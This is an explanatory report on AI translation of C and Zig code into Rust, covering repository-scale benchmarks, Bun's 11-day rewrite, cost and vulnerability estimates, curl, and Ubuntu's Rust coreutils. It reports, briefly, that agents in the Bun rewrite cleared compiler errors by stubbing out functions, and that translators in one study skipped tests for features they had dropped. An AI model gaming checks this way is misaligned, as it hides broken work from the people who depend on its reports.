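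Wallach has also considered whether better language models will make TRACTOR unnecessary. He argues that producing evidence that the Rust is equivalent to the C is harder than translating the code, and that a team will need this evidence before it abandons its old C. His argument is strongest for software with few tests. If a project already has a thorough test suite, a general-purpose model may be enough, as Bun's developers found.

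### Results on whole repositories

Several 2026 studies translate whole repositories rather than small exercises. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest projects of these. It introduces a system called RustPrint and compares it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent.

| System | C code | Compiled | Passed tests | Unsafe code left |
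|---|---|---|---|---|
| RustPrint with GPT-5.4 | 8 repositories, 11,000 to 84,000 lines each | 8 of 8 | 98.7% of tests | in 1.5% of files |
| Claude Code | the same 8 | 8 of 8 | 79.9% of tests | in 8.9% of files |
| ACTOR | 87 repositories, 931 lines on average | 82 of 87 | 56 of 87 repositories | 1% of code |
| ORBIT | 24 repositories, up to 3,621 lines | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 repositories | 0.1% of lines |

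RustPrint first writes documentation for the C project and uses it to plan the Rust version. After translating the code, it documents the Rust version and compares the two sets of documentation to find missing features. It then translates the project's tests and fixes whatever fails. Two earlier AI translators couldn't produce a Rust version that compiled for any of the eight test repositories. c2rust's translations of all eight compiled, but every file contained unsafe code.

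Le-Anh and colleagues noticed that Claude Code and RustPrint each tended to skip tests for features that their own translations had dropped. They therefore had another AI agent adapt each system's tests to run on the other's code. Claude Code passed 94 percent of its own tests but only 66 percent of RustPrint's, so a translator's own tests can evidently make it look much better than it is. RustPrint passed at least 98 percent of both sets.

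RustPrint also kept 98 percent of the original features by the study's measure, compared with 49 percent for Claude Code. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test results, because an AI judge scored the features from documentation, and RustPrint repeatedly revises its code to make its documentation match. The test results also have a limitation, because AI agents translated the tests.

ACTOR's score of 56 out of 87 repositories understates its ability. It passed 82 when it could see the benchmark's tests. Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 repositories it passed only with the tests visible, and attributed just five of the original failures to translation errors. In the other 21, the tests expected behaviour that nobody could have inferred from the C code.

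The amount of unsafe code depends heavily on whether C programs must still be able to call the translation. About 1 percent of ACTOR's Rust code was unsafe on these repositories, compared with 50 percent on the TRACTOR benchmark, where most translations had to work as drop-in replacements for C libraries. A team that replaces a C program one piece at a time will therefore probably have to accept more unsafe code during the transition.

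*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) examined translations of the GNU coreutils, a set of basic command-line programs that includes `tail`. Newer translation tools left less unsafe code but often introduced other problems, such as new ways to crash and slower performance.

### Bun's 11-day rewrite

Companies have begun to use AI-translated code in real products. Bun is a much larger example than Google's giflib rewrite. It runs JavaScript outside the browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, another memory-unsafe language, and its developers kept having to fix memory leaks and use-after-free crashes. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used AI to translate the Zig code into Rust in 11 days.

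Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, so his account also promotes his employer's product. But Anthropic took some risk too, because Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. AI agents then worked out how long each field in the program's data structures had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files, with two AI reviewers checking each change. The first full version had about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

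Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both the old and new versions. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, and says he didn't skip or delete any. Few old C projects have tests this thorough.

The rewrite passed every test but still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, Bun's developers had put a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the step disappeared too.

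Another regression shows the benefit of Rust's checks. The Zig code had an off-by-one error that could write past the end of an array, and the AI copied it into the Rust version. A mistake in the translation then made the error much easier to trigger. The Rust version halted when the error occurred, whereas the Zig version would have written outside the array on macOS and Linux, where its developers had turned off bounds checks for speed.

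Sumner counts 128 bugs from the last Zig release that are fixed in the first Rust release. They range from memory leaks to miscoloured help text. Rust's automatic clean-up of memory fixed several leaks, but the team also did other work after the translation, so not all 128 fixes came from switching to Rust.

In July 2026, two months after the merge, Bun's Rust code contained about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword. They covered some 27,000 of its 780,000 lines, or 3.5 percent, close to the share in Android's Rust. Most of the blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. Sumner expects the number to fall as the team makes the code more idiomatic, but Bun will keep some unsafe code because it still depends on large C and C++ libraries. One is JavaScriptCore, the engine that runs the JavaScript, so a malicious script could still exploit a memory-safety bug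 there.

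## What rewriting legacy code costs and what it leaves unsolved

AI can now translate a large program in days or weeks, so writing the new code is no longer the largest part of the work of replacing old C and C++. People still have to check the new version, persuade others to adopt it and maintain it for years. Whether mass rewriting is worthwhile depends on how much work this takes and how many vulnerabilities it would prevent.

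### The Great Refactor

In *The Great Refactor*, a 2025 paper for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry propose using AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. A new non-profit with tens of engineers and researchers would do the work for about $100 million over five years. The US government would provide most of the money, and technology companies the rest.

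The organisation would look for libraries that a lot of software depends on, with few people working on their security and enough tests to check a translation. IFP suggests starting with parsers (code that reads files and messages), network protocols and system utilities. Parsers are a sensible choice because they handle untrusted data, and Wallach says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80 percent of vulnerabilities in C and C++. But the last two criteria will often conflict, since a library maintained by one or two volunteers is less likely to have thorough tests.

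IFP expects human review to take longer than translation, but the budget allows for little of it. If 50 people worked for five years, each would have to review 400,000 lines a year. Nobody can read that much code carefully, so the plan relies on automatic checks that the translated code behaves the same as the original. Such checks have often passed faulty translations.

Other funders are supporting smaller projects. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and the public funder UK Research and Innovation are paying for a three-year PhD on translating large C codebases (Rudra, 2026, *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*). The student will try the method on two of Ubuntu's security tools, but Canonical has no plans to use the output in either soon. ISRG's *Four Years of Momentum* announces a $100,000 grant for the non-profit's memory-safety work in 2026, a thousandth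 of what IFP asks for. ISRG's work has already produced a Rust version of `sudo`, the tool that runs commands with administrator rights, and Ubuntu now uses this version by default.

### The cost of a line of code

Cost estimates for rewriting code vary widely. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines of code. Using AI models to translate Bun would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026). Stenberg (2026) writes in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that a developer who used AI to rewrite the data-transfer tool curl reported spending $8,600.

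| Project or estimate | Cost | Lines of old code | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate | $1 trillion | 1 billion | $1,000 |
| The Great Refactor | $100 million | 100 million | $1 |
| Bun, model usage only | $165,000 | 535,000 | $0.31 |
| curl, model usage only | $8,600 | 185,000 | $0.05 |

The figures for Bun and curl leave out the people who planned the work, reviewed the code and will have to maintain it. IFP, by contrast, expects to spend about 70 percent of its budget on expert staff.

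Bun's figure also seems to leave out the machines that ran its tests, according to Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026). Lockwood found that by July 27, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a tagged release. Open pull requests (proposed changes) from its AI bot had grown from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, so the bot was evidently proposing changes faster than the team could accept or reject them.

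The table exaggerates how much AI has saved. Sumner thought a small team would have needed a year to rewrite Bun by hand, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. If the team had been five engineers at $300,000 each, the rewrite would have cost $1.5 million, or about $3 a line, so AI made it roughly ten times cheaper, not thousands of times. The $1,000 estimate may include much more than programming, such as the testing and certification that aircraft or medical software needs.

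### Checking the $2 billion saving

IFP estimates that securing 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited incident costs $4.8 million on average, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. It doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities it expects to prevent, but its inputs imply one:

0.5% × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000 per vulnerability

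$2 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 74,000 vulnerabilities

The code would therefore need to contain about 740 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. This is plausible for new code because Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000. But if developers find and fix bugs at the rates seen in large projects, code that started with 1,000 per million lines would have about 20 to 90 left after ten years.

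The vulnerability count for curl also suggests that IFP's estimate is too high. From January to mid-November 2026, the project confirmed 14 vulnerabilities that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Curl has 185,000 lines of code, so that is 76 per million lines, about a tenth of the density IFP's estimate requires. But curl probably has more that nobody has found yet, and the neglected libraries IFP wants to translate may have many more bugs than curl, which researchers search heavily.

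Even at curl's density, the saving would be about $200 million, twice the cost of the project. The true saving could be lower, because this estimate assumes that everyone installs the Rust versions and that those versions contain no costly new bugs. It could also be higher, because a single flaw in a popular library can lead to attacks on thousands of organisations that together cost far more than $4.8 million.

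### curl and the case against rewriting

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, is not persuaded by the two Rust versions of it that appeared in 2026. To produce the more recent one, AI agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in just over three weeks. Stenberg thinks this was possible because curl has excellent documentation and thousands of tests, and because AI models had trained on its code for years.

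During those weeks, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs, including a few vulnerabilities, and the Rust versions have none of these fixes. Stenberg thinks that people rely on curl because its maintainers and users keep improving it and have kept it compatible with other software for decades, and that the choice of language matters much less.

Stenberg also argues that Rust would have prevented only a small part of curl's security problems. The 14 vulnerabilities it would have prevented were 17 percent of the 81 the project had confirmed in 2026.

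The first objection applies mainly to copies made by outsiders. Bun's own developers translated it and then continued developing it in Rust, so they didn't have to keep up with a rival version. AI also reduces the problem by making rewrites faster. At curl's pace, a year-long rewrite by hand would miss around 3,000 bug fixes, compared with 200 for an AI rewrite. Stenberg accepts that agents could translate curl's roughly 11 daily changes as they come in. But people would still have to check those changes and respond to security reports, in a codebase with nearly twice as many lines.

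IFP's organisation would therefore need the support of existing maintainers, many of whom don't know Rust. Even willing maintainers may fail. *Rewriting in Rust* (Maćkowski and Grzelak, 2026) lists curl's own attempt to use hyper, a Rust library for web connections, among Rust projects that ran into serious trouble. The paper recommends adding Rust gradually instead of rewriting everything at once.

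The 17 percent figure is a weaker objection. One commenter replied to Stenberg that preventing 14 vulnerabilities is a good reason to use Rust. A rewrite would also remove memory-safety bugs that nobody has found yet. Memory-safety bugs tend to be more dangerous than others, as their large share of real exploits suggests.

curl's own severity ratings offer only slight support. According to daniel.haxx.se's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the project had published just two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, and the more recent one could cause a buffer overflow. The same post announced a third but withheld the details until a fix was ready. Two or three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

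The benefit of Rust also varies between projects. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, thinks it would have caught about 80 percent of the kernel's past vulnerabilities, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, says that Rust fixes "a few easy bugs" but not errors of logic. Linux developers are adding Rust mainly in new code. By version 7.3, it made up only about 56,000 of the codebase's 31 million lines.

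### Ubuntu's Rust utilities

Ubuntu has replaced its core utilities, such as `cp` and `rm`, with Rust versions from a project called uutils. The uutils developers wrote new programs instead of translating the GNU originals, which are in C. Ubuntu made most of the new programs the default in version 25.10.

Canonical also hired the security firm Zellic to audit the Rust code. Zellic found 113 issues in two rounds, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that seven of the 73 issues found in the first round were critical and 11 were high-impact.

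Canonical published 44 of the issues as official vulnerabilities. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, reproduces the description of each, and none is a memory-safety bug. They include:

| Kind of bug | Example |
|---|---|
| Race condition | `install` deleted a file and then created its replacement. In between, an attacker could add a link that sent the new contents to a protected system file. |
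| Faulty path check | `chmod` refused to change everything under `/`, the root directory, but accepted `/../`, which is the same place. |
| Loose permissions | `nohup` saved a program's output in a file that other users could read. |
| Text encoding | `comm`, which compares files, silently changed any bytes that were not valid text. |
| Lost error | `chmod` reported success if it could change the last file, even if it had failed on earlier ones. |
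| Different behaviour | `kill -1` tried to end every process the user could reach, whereas the GNU version treats the 1 as a signal number and asks for a process. |

About a dozen of the 44 were race conditions. According to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, Rust's standard file functions make these easy to introduce because each call looks up the file's path again. C programmers more often open a file once and reuse that connection, which an attacker can't redirect.

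The security researcher lcamtuf points out that core utilities were never especially prone to memory-safety bugs, but have always been prone to race conditions. The GNU code contained decades of lessons about avoiding race conditions, and the Rust developers had to relearn many of them.

The switch did have a security benefit. corrode lists nine memory errors and crashes that the GNU developers fixed between 2021 and 2026, and says the Rust version shipped no bugs of this kind over a comparable period. A commenter in Hacker News' *Bugs Rust won't catch* disputes this and links to a security advisory as a counterexample. The audit could have missed such bugs, so it can't settle the question.

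The repairs took months. Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of the race conditions. Funk, who also works on the GNU utilities, found three of the published vulnerabilities still present in a fully updated copy of that release. In July, Ubuntu developers had to return temporarily to GNU `cp`. Ubuntu 26.10 completed the switch, according to Holwerda's *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* (2026).

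The audit also led the uutils developers to remove unsafe code and add protections against race conditions, according to their release notes for Rust Coreutils 0.9.0. But the project disclosed four more vulnerabilities in November, the Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Выпуск uutils 0.13, варианта GNU Coreutils на языке Rust* (2026). The worst, which scored 9.9 out of 10, let someone hide code in a file of translated messages, and the build process then inserted that code into the finished programs.

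An AI translator that works from the C code might avoid some of these mistakes, because that code includes the protections earlier programmers added. It could also drop those protections when it replaces C's file operations with more idiomatic Rust ones. Ordinary tests would probably not detect the loss, since they rarely simulate an attacker who swaps files while a command is running.

### What a complete rewrite would leave exposed

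In the slides for his talk *Memory Safety at Scale*, Alex Rebert (2026), who works on memory safety at Google, suggests that the whole transition might take until 2060, or until 2035 if AI makes software development 10 to 100 times faster. Both dates have question marks and are not forecasts. Counting from 2026, the faster transition would take nine years instead of 34, or about a quarter of the time. The transition would speed up less than programming if testing, adoption and the replacement of old devices took much of the time.

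Rebert describes one future in which AI progress levels off and mass rewriting remains impractical, and another in which a "Great Rewrite" takes place. The rewrites of Bun and curl make the second seem more likely, at least for software with good tests. But some memory-safety problems would remain even after such a rewrite.

One remaining gap is in language runtimes that generate code. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, turns a web page's script into machine code while the page is open. If V8 were written in Rust, Rust's compiler would check the engine but not the machine code it produces. The engine might leave out an array's bounds check because it wrongly calculated that the script could never go past the end. An attacker could then read or write other memory, even if every line of the engine were safe Rust.

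Operating systems and firmware have a similar problem because they control hardware. A network card can write incoming data straight into memory at an address its driver supplies. If the driver supplies the wrong address or frees the memory too early, the card can overwrite something else. The Rust compiler can't prevent this because it has no information about what the card does.

Rebert also expects parts of kernels and open-source libraries to stay in C and C++, and bugs in that code can still affect Rust programs that call it. Even programs written entirely in Rust depend on its standard library, which has had memory-safety bugs. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces the recent ones to unsafe code that wrongly relied on other code not to halt partway, on its users' code to be correct, or on the underlying system.

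A rewrite also doesn't protect devices and programs that never receive it, as IFP acknowledges. curl's developers described how a large US power company found an outdated, vulnerable copy of curl's library on a Windows machine and asked them to upgrade it. The developers couldn't, because another application had installed the file, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Thousands of Windows applications use the library, and many include their own copy. A Rust version of curl would reach these machines just as slowly as any other update.

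### Protecting code that stays in C

Some protections work without translating the code. Fil-C, a compiler that adds memory-safety checks to C and C++ programs, can stop spatial and temporal errors. But Rebert quotes estimates that a program compiled with it may need up to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. That could be acceptable for a small tool, but not for most browsers or phones.

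Newer processors can do some of the checking in hardware. With memory tagging, the processor gives each block of memory a small number, or tag, and gives the same tag to pointers that may use the block. The processor halts a program that uses a pointer with the wrong tag. Wallach notes that Apple has included a version of this in the iPhone 17 and M5 Macs. The tags have only four bits, which allows 16 values, so a stray pointer can have the right tag by chance.

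CHERI, a processor design that began in research, stores the limits of each block of memory in the pointer itself. The processor can then stop any access outside those limits, even in old C code that nobody can rewrite. Use-after-free bugs are harder to stop, because the hardware has to find pointers to memory that the program has already freed. Rebert says that prototypes that do this, for example by scanning memory, still have high overhead.

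Memory tagging and CHERI both require new processors, so neither can protect the computers and devices already in use.
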